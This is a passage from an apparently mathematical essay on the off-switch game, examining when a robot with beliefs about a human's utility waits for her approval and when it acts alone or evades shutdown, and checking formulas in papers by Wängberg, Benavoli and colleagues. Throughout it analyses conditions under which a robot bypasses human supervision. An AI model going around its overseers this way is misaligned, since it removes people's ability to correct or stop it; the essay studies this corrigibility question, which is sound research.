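The application to the off-switch game is new, but the identity is well known in discrete choice theory. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) shows that the entropy of a logit choice equals the average disturbance attached to the chosen option, apart from a constant. The constant, about 0.577 when β = 1, is the mean of each Gumbel term, and it cancels when the robot compares its options. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) derives the average for each option separately. If an option has probability q, its disturbance when it is chosen averages −ln q above the constant, so rarer choices have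 larger average disturbances. In the example, this is 0.313 when she approves and 1.313 when she vetoes. Weighting these by their probabilities, 73.1% and 26.9%, gives 0.582 again.

Fosgerau and colleagues also prove that for any choice probabilities produced by additive disturbances, some model of *rational inattention* produces the same ones. In such a model, the person does not know what the options are worth and must spend money, time or effort to learn about them. She makes errors because she acquires less than full information. This account can weaken the robot's incentive further, because answering takes effort that she would not have to spend if the robot acted alone.

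Suppose she thinks the act is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and the unit cost of information is 1. She then gathers enough information to answer correctly 73.1% of the time, at a cost of ln 2 − 0.582 = 0.111. For a robot that already knows the act is worth +1, Δ is −0.269 − 0.111 = −0.380. This example departs from the original game, in which she knows U. If she knew what the robot knows, she would approve at once, with no information cost.

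### Gaussian noise and the threshold of uncertainty

When ε is Gaussian, π(U) = Φ(U/τ) and s² = σ² + τ². The human approves when U + ε is positive, which has probability Φ(μ/s). The average slope of her choice rule is the density of U + ε at zero, φ(μ/s)/s. By Stein's lemma, waiting on the error reading is worth

μΦ(μ/s) + (σ²/s)φ(μ/s), and so Δ(error) = (σ²/s)φ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s).

Benavoli and colleagues had already derived a more general formula, in which the value of switching off is also uncertain. It reduces to the formula above when that value is 0 and the combined variance of their two noise terms is τ². Their robot's payoff from waiting includes the utility of the option the human picks but not the noise in her choice, so they treat the noise as a mistake.

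The payoff reading has s in place of σ²/s, so the gap between the readings is (τ²/s)φ(μ/s). Both versions of Δ contain the same probability that she overrules the robot. They differ only in how much of the variation behind her answers counts as welfare. The table compares them for μ = 1 and τ = 2.

| σ | She approves | Δ if ε is a private payoff | Δ if ε is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1% | +0.396 | −0.309 |
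| 0.5 | 68.6% | +0.417 | −0.271 |
| 1 | 67.3% | +0.480 | −0.166 |
| 1.5 | 65.5% | +0.576 | −0.013 |
| 2 | 63.8% | +0.698 | +0.168 |

On the error reading, the term that measures how well her answers track U is only 0.043 at σ = 0.5, while the expected loss from being overruled is 0.314. At σ = 2, the term is 0.530 and the loss is 0.362. The incentive turns positive near σ = 1.54. Logistic noise with the same standard deviation as the noise used here, 2, has a β of about 1.10, and the condition σ² > 2β|μ| then gives a threshold of about σ = 1.48, so the choice between these two kinds of noise matters little here.

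With a rational human and no disturbance, Δ = 0.396 at σ = 2. Adding the disturbance raises Δ to 0.698 if the disturbance is a private payoff and lowers Δ to 0.168 if it is a mistake.

### When the reading reverses the decision

If the robot is certain of U, and U is not 0, the sign of Δ always depends on which reading of the noise is used. Under the soft-max rule, Δ is positive on the payoff reading and negative on the error reading, however small the noise. For a sale known to be worth 10, with β = 5, Δ is +0.63 on the payoff reading and −1.19 on the error reading.

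Uncertainty about U can remove the conflict. In the original car sale, where the robot assigns a 60% chance to +10 and 40% to −10, Δ is 4.63 on the payoff reading and 2.81 on the error reading. The robot waits on both readings, and the choice of reading changes only how much it would give up for an answer. Likewise, any robot with a Gaussian belief that faces a soft-max human waits on both readings if σ² is above 2β|μ|. Below that threshold, the robot waits if it treats her noise as private payoffs but bypasses her if it treats the noise as error.

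The two readings can conflict again if asking carries a penalty. At σ = 2 in the table, both readings favour waiting when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the robot still asks on the payoff reading, where its gain before the penalty is 0.698, but not on the error reading, where that gain is 0.168. Agreement on the sign of Δ is therefore reliable only if the smaller value exceeds the penalty.

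Real noise is probably a mixture. The human's sister may want the car on some days, and on others the human may misread her phone. Suppose a disturbance is a private payoff with probability κ and a mistake otherwise, regardless of its size, and the robot cannot tell which. Then

Δ = Δ(error) + κ(Δ(payoff) − Δ(error)).

For U = β = 1, this is positive when κ exceeds 0.269/0.582, or about 46%. The same formula applies if κ is the robot's probability that all her noise is private payoffs. The threshold is higher when the stakes are large compared with the noise. For a known sale worth 10, it is 65% with β = 5 and 83% with β = 2. A rare veto made for a private reason gains her only about β on average, because a logistic disturbance big enough to cause the veto usually exceeds u by only a little, whereas a mistaken veto loses her all of u.

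For Gaussian noise, one condition covers the whole range from pure error to pure private payoff. With z = |μ|/s, the robot should wait when

(σ² + κτ²)/(σ² + τ²) > zΦ(−z)/φ(z).

The left side is the share of the variance in U + ε that comes from the human's welfare. The right side depends on how far the robot's best guess is from zero and is always below 100%. It is about 44% at z = 0.5, 66% at z = 1 and 84% at z = 2. On the payoff reading, κ is 1 and the left side is 100%, so the robot always waits. On the error reading, κ is 0 and only the robot's uncertainty about U counts toward the left side. With μ = 1 and τ = 2, the robot waits only if κ is above 44% when it is certain of U, above 26% when σ = 1, and above about 2% when σ = 1.5.

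A similar reversal occurs in pension policy. Employees often stay with their plan's default contribution rate, as if leaving it had a cost. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, allow any share of this apparent cost to be real and treat the rest as a mistake. Standard methods can estimate the apparent cost from people's choices, but not the share that is real. At the firm they study, if employees who make an active choice choose well, the best policy is to make employees choose for themselves when less than 8% of the apparent cost is real (about $160 for the median employee), and otherwise to set the default that the fewest employees leave.

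Mistakes are a reason for the employer to ask employees, but a reason for the robot not to ask the human. The difference arises because the apparent cost keeps employees from choosing at all, while the disturbance in the off-switch game corrupts the choice itself. Goldin and Reck also find that whether the cost is real or a mistake usually matters little if the employer can only pick a default and cannot induce an active choice. The distinction would likewise not matter to a robot that had to consult the human before every act. It matters to a robot that can bypass her, has a firm opinion about U, and knows that she sometimes disagrees.

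## Check whose utility the robot maximises in published random-utility models

An author can give the human a "random utility function" and still treat her noise as a mistake. The phrase describes how she chooses, but the robot's incentive depends on the payoffs the author gives the robot. Wängberg and colleagues and Benavoli and colleagues both give the human random utilities but leave the randomness out of the utility that the robot maximises, so their models belong to the error reading.

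### A rational player who wants the opposite

Wängberg and colleagues' Proposition 4 replaces the erring human with a rational player whose utility function is u with probability p and −u otherwise. This works only for two options. With a third, such as sending the proposal back for changes, an erring human might pick the middle-ranked option, which neither u nor −u ranks first.

Nature draws both U and the human's utility function, and the robot sees neither. Grouping the branches by the sign of U gives four subgames. The table shows the payoffs if the act goes ahead, with every gain scaled to 1 and every loss to −1. Otherwise, both players get 0.

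| Sign of U | Human's utility function | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | u | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | −u | 1 | −1 |
| Negative | u | −1 | −1 |
| Negative | −u | −1 | 1 |

The robot's payoff depends on the sign of U and never on the human's utility function. When a human with utility function −u vetoes a good act, she avoids a loss according to −u, but the robot still forgoes a gain of 1. The function −u only generates her wrong choices and is not part of the welfare that the robot pursues, so the model treats those choices as errors, in different notation. Wängberg and colleagues make much the same point when they write that a robot that considers the human too irrational will not let her decide, "even if R's purpose is to maximize H's payoff".

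Suppose the robot knows that a sale is worth +10, and p is 0.8. In the published model, waiting is worth 8 and selling at once is worth 10, so Δ = −2. The payoff reading would require −u to be her actual utility function on one day in five. The sale would then be worth −10 to her on those days, so selling at once would average 6. Waiting would still be worth 8, because she would veto the sale on those days and approve it on the others, so Δ would be +2. Selling at once is worth less under this reading because the disturbance to her payoff, −20 on one day in five, averages −4 rather than zero.

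The construction is not purification either, because the disturbance that turns u into −u has size 2|U| and nothing in the model makes it shrink.

### The case against soft-max

Wängberg and colleagues give two reasons for replacing the soft-max human. The first is that she leaves the analysis "not fully game-theoretic", since game theory assumes rational players. Game theorists may prefer strictly rational players, but they also study noisy ones. McKelvey and Palfrey had defined an equilibrium for such players, quantal response equilibrium (QRE), 22 years earlier. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes logit QRE as the resting point of a process in which every agent plays against the others using soft-max at a fixed noise level, and adds that many multi-agent programs run exactly this process. Replacing the soft-max human also makes no difference to the robot, which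 faces the same choice frequencies and has the same payoffs.

Their second reason is that soft-max choices and normally distributed beliefs are "typically not realistic assumptions", but they present no data on this. Later evidence supports soft-max fairly well, at least in strategic games. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) fits logit QRE to twelve games that people played in experiments by Selten and Chmura. The average mismatch between predicted and observed play, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.0093, roughly the mismatch between a fair coin and one that lands heads 56 or 57% of the time. A richer model reduced this to 0.0040 and had the lowest mismatch in nine of the twelve games, so the logit form doesn't capture everything about how people played. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a study of computer security games, calls quantal response a "coarse approximation"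 of human choice with substantial empirical support, which seems about right.

One of Wängberg and colleagues' examples, stock trading, is a better argument against soft-max than either of their stated reasons. They note that a person cannot process the data within milliseconds. Under the soft-max rule, someone deciding on a large enough trade almost never errs. But a trader with a millisecond to decide would err on large trades too, because they would not have time to take in the trade's size.

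Their other example is the inconsistent preferences that Maurice Allais described in 1953, such as a strong liking for certainty that expected utility theory cannot accommodate. Allais presented these as the choices of a rational person. Modelling them as occasional maximisation of −u assumes that the person is wrong, which is the point on which the two readings differ.

The definition Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0) already applies to any belief and any choice rule. Only Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needs a Gaussian belief. Wängberg and colleagues add the claim that a few summary statistics are enough to compute Δ.

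### Two misprints and the correct condition

Their main result is easier to check in shorter notation. Let G be the robot's expected gain from good acts, Pr(U ≥ 0)E[U | U ≥ 0], and let L be its expected loss from bad ones, Pr(U < 0)E[|U| | U < 0]. Acting at once has expected value G − L. Let r₊ and r₋ be the probabilities that the human answers correctly when the act is good and when it is bad.

If the robot waits, it collects the gains she correctly approves and suffers the losses she wrongly approves, so waiting is worth

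r₊G − (1 − r₋)L.

This agrees with the proof of their Theorem 9 and with the explanation that follows it. But the theorem as printed has r₋ where the proof has 1 − r₋, so it counts a loss for every bad act that she correctly vetoes. With a perfectly rational human, waiting would then be worth G − L, the same as acting, and the robot could never gain from her answer. In the car sale, G = 6 and L = 4. With a human who is right 80% of the time, the printed formula gives waiting a value of 1.6, so the robot would sell without asking, which is worth 2. The correct value of waiting is 4.

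Corollary 10 is meant to say when the robot should act instead of waiting. In this notation, the printed condition is

−r₊G − r₋L > 0.

Neither term can be positive, so the condition never holds, and a robot that followed it would never prefer acting to waiting. The mistake is a missing G. It appears without explanation in the third line of the proof, and the algebra is right from there on. Subtracting the value of waiting from G − L gives the correct condition for acting:

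(1 − r₊)G > r₋L.

The left side is what her mistaken vetoes would forgo, and the right side is what her correct vetoes would save. The corollary does not compare waiting with shutting down, which takes a second condition. The robot prefers shutting down to waiting when (1 − r₋)L > r₊G, meaning that her mistaken approvals would do more harm than her correct ones do good. Putting the two comparisons together,

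Δ = min(r₋L − (1 − r₊)G, r₊G − (1 − r₋)L).

For the car sale with an 80% accurate human, this is min(3.2 − 1.2, 4.8 − 0.8) = 2, as before. With r₊ = r₋ = 1 it becomes min(L, G), the formula for a rational human.

### When accuracy depends on the stakes

Four numbers can replace the five statistics that Wängberg and colleagues call "sufficient and necessary", because the formula uses the probabilities and averages only through the products G and L. The five statistics are also not sufficient when the human's accuracy varies with the size of the stakes, and the resulting error can reverse the robot's decision even after one corrects the misprints.

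Suppose the robot's belief about an act has three possible values, and the human follows the soft-max rule with β = 1.

| U | Probability | She approves | Contribution to the value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 73.1% | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 98.2% | 0.786 |
| −3 | 0.1 | 4.7% | −0.014 |

Waiting is worth 1.283 and acting at once is worth 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.2, so Δ = +0.083 and the robot should wait.

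The corrected formula leads to the opposite decision. With G = 1.5 and L = 0.3, the human is right about good acts (0.7 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 98.2%)/0.9 = 78.7% of the time, and about bad ones 95.3% of the time. The formula then gives waiting a value of 0.787 × 1.5 − 0.047 × 0.3 = 1.166, so Δ = −0.034 and the robot acts without asking. The formula goes wrong because it applies the same average error rate to the acts worth 1 and 4, when most of the human's errors concern the act worth 1.

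The argument behind the formula is that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by a positive number does not change how anyone plays it, so that only the sign of U matters. That is true within one subgame. But the robot does not know which subgame it is in, and when it averages over them it needs to know how much is at stake in each. Using average gains and losses restores some of this information but loses the connection between the size of the stakes and her accuracy. The exact value of waiting exceeds the formula's by

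Pr(U ≥ 0)Cov(π(U), U | U ≥ 0) + Pr(U < 0)Cov(π(U), U | U < 0).

In the example, this is 0.117 + 0. The sum is zero if her errors are independent of the size of U once its sign is known, for example if she misreads one message in five regardless of its content. It is also zero if U has only one possible size on each side of 0, so the formula works for the car sale even with a soft-max human. If the human approves more readily as U rises, neither covariance can be negative. The formula can then understate the value of waiting but cannot overstate it, so the only mistake it can cause is for the robot to bypass her when it should wait.

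A simple repair is to weight her accuracy by the stakes instead of counting each decision equally. r₊ then becomes E[π(U)U | U ≥ 0]/E[U | U ≥ 0], and r₋ is defined in the same way from the vetoed losses. In the example, r₊ rises from 78.7% to 86.5%, and the formula gives +0.083. But this weighting requires knowing how her accuracy varies with U, so the formula no longer works without a model of her errors.

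### Noise in the human's type

Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who sometimes minimises her utility is counterintuitive. This objection matters little with two options, because minimising utility then means picking the worse one. They also describe Wängberg and colleagues' model as one in which Nature decides whether the robot is uncertain, though the probability in that model is the probability that U is positive or zero. Their stronger objection is that the robot in that model never learns what the human wants.

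In their own version, a signalling game, the human's type consists of a utility function ν and a set of noise terms n. She first sends a message, which is a record of her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses it to estimate ν, and then decides what to do about a new option x that could replace the status quo o. Their running example is a risotto, where o is the best recipe she knows and x is the robot's suggestion. If the robot defers, she picks x when

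ν(x) + n(x) > ν(o) + n(o),

and the robot receives ν(x) if she picks x and ν(o) if she picks o. The noise helps to determine which recipe she gets but not how much she enjoys it.

Lemma 4.1 gives the robot's expected payoff from deferring when its estimates of ν(x) and ν(o) are jointly Gaussian. Only the difference between the options matters, so let U = ν(x) − ν(o), with mean μ and variance σ², and ε = n(x) − n(o), with variance τ². (The paper uses σ for the standard deviation of each separate noise term, so τ is √2 times the paper's σ.) The gain from deferring rather than keeping the old recipe is the value of waiting already derived for Gaussian errors, μΦ(μ/s) + (σ²/s)φ(μ/s), with s² = σ² + τ².

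If the noisy comparison Y = U + ε comes out at some value y, the robot's best estimate of U is

E[U | Y = y] = μ + (σ²/s²)(y − μ).

The fraction σ²/s² is the share of the variance in her comparison that reflects real differences in utility. The robot multiplies her comparison by this fraction because the rest of the variance is error.

### What changes when the noise enters the payoffs

Now suppose the noise is part of her enjoyment, so the robot receives ν(x) + n(x) or ν(o) + n(o). Her choices stay the same, but the robot gains Y instead of U. It no longer discounts her comparison, so σ²/s² becomes 1, which gives the earlier formula for Gaussian private payoffs.

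This change overturns half of their Proposition 4.1, which states when deferring is the robot's best move. The table shows the proposition's four cases, excluding exact ties between the options, followed by the result for a noisy human when the noise counts as part of the utility the robot maximises.

| | Robot certain of ν | Robot uncertain of ν |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
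| Noise outside the payoffs (as published) | Deferring is never best | Depends on the numbers in Lemma 4.1 |
| Noise inside the payoffs | Deferring is best | Deferring is best |

The last row follows from the earlier guarantee for private payoffs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must be uncertain about ν to leave its off switch alone when the human is noisy. If the noise is part of the payoffs, the robot would leave the switch alone even if it knew ν perfectly, because it still would not know n.

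The same applies to their 1,000 simulations. Every option in them had noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot that kept a single best guess from 30 comparisons never deferred.

Suppose the best guess is that the new recipe is better by 1. The human picks it 76% of the time, so under the published payoffs deferring is worth 0.76 and Δ = −0.24. If the noise counted as part of the human's utility, deferring would be worth 1.20 and Δ would be +0.20. The single-guess robot would then defer every time, although the simulated humans and their 30 comparisons would be the same. The experiment's result therefore depends on treating the noise as error, and the simulated data cannot test whether that is correct.

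Two passages in the paper do not fit its payoffs. One line in the proof of Lemma 4.1 gives ν(x) + n(x) as the quantity to average, though the expression that follows is correct for ν(x) alone. In the other passage, Benavoli and colleagues argue that the human normally has no reason to deceive the robot, since it is trying to help her. They then consider a human for whom x is better but who would pick o because of noise, and they say that her best message is one that makes the robot think o is better. Under the published payoffs, that message would harm her, and it is her best message only if the noise is part of what she wants.

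Their definition of equilibrium has a similar problem, because it requires the human's final choice to maximise her own utility. If her utility is ν, a noisy human violates that requirement. If it is ν + n, she meets it, but the robot is not maximising her utility. The model is consistent if she chooses by ν + n and the robot's payoffs contain only ν. Wängberg and colleagues made the same division with −u and u.

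The paper's second model of limited rationality has no random noise, but the human cannot tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than some threshold. If the difference is above the threshold, she chooses correctly, so a robot that is certain of ν does as well by deferring as by taking the best alternative. Benavoli and colleagues nevertheless repeat the conclusion that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone. By their Proposition 4.2, this is true only below the threshold.

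### The December 2025 sequel

A longer paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keeps the same payoffs. Its reply to critics openly states the error reading, that humans may "mistakenly state the wrong preference with some probability". The paper also corrects a mistake in the robot's formula for learning from past choices. Lemma 4.1 already had the right scale, but the earlier version of the formula divided the utility difference by the standard deviation of one noise term instead of that of the difference between two, which is √2 times as large. For a utility difference of 1 and noise with standard deviation 1 on each option, the correction lowers the probability of a correct choice from 84% to 76%.

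The sequel also covers how the robot should pick its proposal. A "collaborative" robot proposes the option with the highest value of deferring. A "corporate" robot proposes whatever the human is most likely to approve, because approval is its objective. Suppose two proposals each have an expected advantage of 1 over the status quo, but the robot is certain about the first and has a standard deviation of 2 for the second. With the same noise as before, the human would approve the first 76% of the time and the second 66% of the time, so the corporate robot proposes the first. Deferring is worth 0.76 for the first and 1.26 for the second, so the collaborative robot proposes the second.

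A new explanation of where noise comes from is most relevant to the choice between readings. People often care about several things they cannot easily trade off, so they improvise when forced to choose. Benavoli and colleagues model a human with two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, which she weights by w and 1 − w, where w varies a little from one choice to the next. Their Lemma 4 shows that her choices look like those of a person with Gaussian noise. The noise is larger when the two utilities rank the options in opposite orders.

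Let w have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If an option is better by 1 on the first utility and equal on the second, its average advantage is 0.5 and she always picks it. If it is better by 3 on the first and worse by 2 on the second, its average advantage is still 0.5, but she picks it only about 84% of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues call this human fully rational, yet conclude that a robot certain of her utilities would evade her supervision. That follows only if the robot values the outcome at her average weights and treats each day's departure from them as a mistake. Under that assumption, Δ for the option with the conflict is −0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08. If the day's weights are instead what she really cares about that day, the option's worth to her has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and Δ is +0.04. The lemma therefore provides a plausible source of noise but does not establish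 whether the noise matters to her welfare.

Their remedy is to let the human say that two options are incomparable. The robot's payoff becomes a list of utilities instead of a single number, and if the human chooses without noise, once again no other move is better than deferring on every utility.

For shutdown commands, the sequel proposes a different kind of utility function. If obeying a command only added a bonus to the robot's utility, the bonus would have to exceed anything the robot could gain by finishing its work, and no finite bonus is large enough when the number of tasks has no limit. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank outcomes first by whether the robot obeyed and only then by how well the task went. This ranking is called non-Archimedean because no gain in the second layer can make up for a loss in the first. They put the human's noise only in the second layer because they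 consider a shutdown command simple enough for anyone to get right. Such a robot obeys the command on either reading of the noise, even when the human gives it by mistake. The reading still matters in the second layer, which determines whether the robot should consult her about a new act.

### How to classify a model from its payoffs

The name of a model is a poor guide to its reading of the noise. The following steps use only its equations:

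1. Write down the condition under which the human approves, and list the random terms in it.
2. Write down what the robot receives if she approves, if she vetoes, and if it acts without asking. Look for the same random terms.
3. A term that is missing from all three payoffs is an error. A term that is there both when she approves and when the robot acts alone is a private payoff from the outcome. If it is there only after the robot has waited, it is a private payoff from the button.
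4. Check the result with one number. Make the robot certain of everything except the random terms, and compare waiting with its best alternative. An error makes waiting worse. A private payoff makes it better or leaves it equal, as long as any payoffs from the buttons average zero.

The numerical check is useful when a model leaves the payoff implicit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that a sequential form of QRE with one agent reduces to the soft Bellman operator, which is common in reinforcement learning. This operator assigns a decision the value β ln Σ exp(value of option/β). For a human who can approve an act worth u or veto it for 0, this is β ln(1 + exp(u/β)), the value of waiting under the payoff reading. A programmer who uses this formula for the human's move counts the human's noise as welfare, perhaps unintentionally.

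| Model | Example | Waiting | Best alternative | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | U = 10, β = 5 | 8.81 | 10 | Error |
| Wängberg and colleagues | U = 10, p = 0.8 | 8 | 10 | Error |
| Benavoli and colleagues | U = 1, noise of 1 on each option | 0.76 | 1 | Error |
| Soft Bellman operator | U = 10, β = 5 | 10.63 | 10 | Payoff |

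## Choose the form of the error

The published off-switch models all treat the human's noise as error but give the error different forms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use soft-max, Benavoli and colleagues mostly use Gaussian noise, and Wängberg and colleagues start from a human who errs with a fixed probability. These forms differ most when the stakes are high, so two people who err equally often overall can give the robot opposite incentives.

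### What a certain robot loses by waiting

If the robot knows that an act is worth u, its expected loss from waiting is |u| times the probability that the human answers wrongly. The table compares three humans who are each right 88.1% of the time when the stakes are 10. One follows the soft-max rule with β = 5, one has Gaussian noise with τ = 8.5, and one errs 11.9% of the time whatever the stakes.

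| Stakes | Loss, soft-max | Loss, Gaussian | Loss, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 119 |

Under soft-max, the loss peaks at 0.278β, when |U| = 1.28β. Under Gaussian noise, the loss is |U|Φ(−|U|/τ), which peaks at about 0.17τ, when |U| = 0.75τ and the human errs 23% of the time. Under a constant error rate q, the loss is q|U|, which grows without bound as |U| increases.

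A bound of this kind exists for any additive disturbance with mean zero and a fixed distribution. By the inequality used earlier for small disturbances, she errs with probability at most E|ε|/|u|, so the expected loss is at most E|ε|, and at most half of that because ε has mean zero. Assuming additive noise of this kind therefore means assuming that the human's mistakes do limited damage on average, however much is at stake. A constant error rate requires a disturbance that grows with U, such as the switch from u to −u in Wängberg and colleagues' model.

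Suppose that, for the toddler in the self-driving car, driving on is worth 1,000 more than stopping in traffic. A soft-max toddler with β = 5 would practically never press the off switch by mistake, so the car would lose nothing by waiting for the toddler's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this conclusion by giving the toddler a large β. An error rate of 40% at these stakes requires a β of about 2,470. But with that β, the toddler would pick the better of two snacks only 50.1% of the time when it is worth 10 more. Real toddlers are much better at choosing snacks than at judging traffic, and no single β describes both. If the toddler instead had a constant error rate of 40% on driving decisions, the car's expected loss from waiting would be 400.

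### A constant rate of error

The corrected formula of Wängberg and colleagues is exact for a human who errs with probability q regardless of the stakes. For μ above 0, it reduces to

Δ = E[max(−U, 0)] − qE|U|,

so the robot should wait if and only if

E[max(−U, 0)]/E|U| > q.

The left side is the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, with each case weighted by its stakes. In the car sale it is 4/10, so the robot does not wait if she errs more than 40% of the time. For μ below 0, max(U, 0) replaces max(−U, 0).

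With a Gaussian belief, the left side depends only on the ratio of μ to σ, so multiplying every payoff by 100 does not change it. It is 22% when μ is half a standard deviation above zero, 7.1% at one standard deviation and 0.42% at two. Under soft-max, the robot waits when σ² > 2β|μ|, and multiplying the payoffs by 100 while β stays the same makes the ratio of σ² to 2β|μ| 100 times larger. An analyst who uses soft-max for important decisions therefore builds in a strong reason for the robot to defer.

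The two forms of error can lead the robot to opposite decisions even when they imply the same overall error rate. Let μ = 2 and σ = 1. A soft-max human with β = 0.2 errs on about 1.7% of the acts the robot might propose, nearly all of them worth close to zero. Δ is then about +0.004, so the robot defers to her. If she errs at the same rate regardless of what the act is worth, Δ is about −0.026 and the robot acts without her.

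Researchers who train AI systems on human comparisons have long combined the two forms. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people chose between pairs of short clips, and the model of their choices added a 10% chance of a random answer to the soft-max rule. The paper's reason was that raters have a constant probability of error, even when one clip is far better. A random answer is right half the time, so the modelled error rate never falls below 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the 2017 paper did not explain the choice of 10%, and fits the figure to data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, reverses a fixed fraction of the answers.

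For any belief the robot might have, a floor of q changes the soft-max incentive to

Δ = (1 − 2q)Δ(soft-max) − q|μ|.

A small error floor has little effect on Δ when the robot is uncertain, but a large effect when the robot is confident and much is at stake. In the car sale with β = 5, a 5% floor lowers Δ only from 2.81 to 2.43. For an act the robot knows is worth 1,000, the same floor lowers Δ from almost exactly 0 to −50.

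*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people giving this sort of feedback erred between 12% and 37% of the time. If those errors did not depend on the stakes, a robot with a Gaussian belief would wait for the most accurate of these people only if |μ| were below about 0.78σ, and for the least accurate only below about 0.21σ. But an overall error rate does not show whether the errors fell on close calls, and if they did, the robot should wait much more often.

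### Paying to avoid slips

Soft-max (logit) choice can also come from a human who knows what she wants but has to make an effort to carry it out. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derived it from a control-cost model, in which the person's goal includes both the outcome and the disutility of the effort. They published a version in 2002 under another title.

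Suppose that without any effort her finger would land on either button equally often. To approve with probability p instead of 1/2, she pays β(ln 2 − H(p)), where H is the entropy of her choice. She therefore picks p to maximise

pu − β(ln 2 − H(p)).

The slope of H is ln((1 − p)/p), so at the best p the odds of approval are exp(u/β) to 1, which is the soft-max rule. Her utility after subtracting the effort is β ln(1 + exp(u/β)) − β ln 2.

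At U = β = 1, the effort reduces her utility by 0.111, which lowers Δ from −0.269 for the mistakes alone to −0.380. These figures match the earlier example of a human who gave up utility for information, although this human already knows U.

In general, control costs give the incentive for private payoffs minus β ln 2:

Δ(control costs) = Δ(payoff) − β ln 2.

If the robot is certain of U, Δ(payoff) is at most β ln 2, so the result is never positive. As the stakes rise, the loss from plain soft-max error falls towards zero, but here the loss rises towards 0.693β, because the human has to work hard to avoid mistakes. With β = 5, Δ is −2.83 for an act known to be worth 10 and −3.47 for one known to be worth 1,000. An uncertain robot may still gain by asking, as in the original car sale, where Δ is +1.17.

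Mattsson and Weibull point out that their approach, unlike the usual random utility model, adjusts the achieved utility for the number of options. This removes the odd result that any extra button makes asking more valuable. With u = 10 and β = 5, asking is worth 7.17 to a human with one approval button and one veto button. Adding a second approval button raises that to 8.30, because a careless press is more likely to be right. Adding a second veto button instead lowers it to 5.70.

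*Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) also subtracts a penalty from the person's utility for reducing mistakes, measured as a fall in entropy. It pairs this with a neural model in which the brain's representation of value is itself random and depends on the context. The utility that drives the choice therefore fluctuates, but the fluctuations are imprecision, and a robot would be wrong to treat them as changes in the human's welfare.

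### Deciding how closely to look

Under control costs the human knows U, whereas under rational inattention she has to give up utility to learn about it. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) measures the information she gets by the expected fall in the entropy of her belief, and β now stands for the utility she gives up per unit of information. The paper motivates this measure by imagining someone who gives up utility for each yes-or-no question she asks.

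For a human who can approve an act worth U or veto it for 0, their main theorem gives

π(U) = p₀exp(U/β)/(p₀exp(U/β) + 1 − p₀),

where p₀ is her overall probability of approving, averaged over everything U might be. Her prior belief tilts the soft-max curve towards the answer that seemed better before she looked. If her belief about U is symmetric around 0, then p₀ is 1/2 and the plain soft-max rule returns.

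In the car sale, the robot and the human both give a 60% chance to +10 and 40% to −10. With β = 5, solving for p₀ gives 63.1%. The human wrongly vetoes 7.3% of good sales and wrongly approves 18.8% of bad ones. A plain soft-max human errs on 11.9% of each, but the two are equally accurate overall. Her decisions are worth 4.81, and subtracting 1.54 for her attention and 2 for the sale's expected value gives Δ = +1.27.

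That Δ is positive here is no accident of the numbers. If the human shares the robot's belief and chooses her attention optimally, Δ can never be negative. She could approve everything without looking, which has an expected value of μ and costs nothing. She could also veto everything without looking, which gives 0 and costs nothing. Her best plan must be at least as good as both, so

E[π(U)U] − (cost of attention) ≥ max(μ, 0).

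The right side is what the robot can achieve alone. Because the robot holds the same belief, it computes the same expectation on the left, so Δ ≥ 0. The proof does not depend on the entropy formula and works for any cost of attention that is zero for someone who learns nothing.

Matějka and McKay's results also show when Δ is strictly positive. They prove that p₀ maximises βE[ln(p₀exp(U/β) + 1 − p₀)]. At p₀ = 1 the slope of this expression is β(1 − E[exp(−U/β)]), so always approving is best only if E[exp(−U/β)] is at most 1. Similarly, always vetoing is best only if E[exp(U/β)] is at most 1. For a Gaussian belief, she looks into the matter exactly when

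σ² > 2β|μ|.

This is the condition under which a robot should wait for a human who makes plain soft-max errors. When it fails, the plain soft-max human would do harm, so the robot bypasses her, whereas the inattentive human gives the answer the robot would have chosen anyway, so Δ is 0. Waiting for the inattentive human is harmless but useless as a safeguard, because she approves proposals unread, and even a slight drawback to interrupting her gives the robot a reason to act alone.

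The guarantee fails when the robot knows more than the human does. Suppose the robot has had the car valued and is now sure that the sale is worth +10, while she still thinks the probability of that is 60%. She vetoes the sale 7.3% of the time, which loses 0.73 on average, and her attention subtracts another 1.54, so Δ = −2.27. The loss is larger if she distrusts the robot and thinks that only 5% of its proposals are worth +10 and the rest are worth −10. With β = 5, she then vetoes every proposal without reading it, so Δ = −10 for a robot that knows its proposal is worth +10.

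Garber and colleagues prove a related result for rational humans whose attention takes no effort. If the robot already knows everything relevant that the human observes, there is an optimal plan in which it never waits. In the car example, the robot could restore the guarantee by showing her the valuation before she decides how closely to look, if she believes it and can read it without effort.

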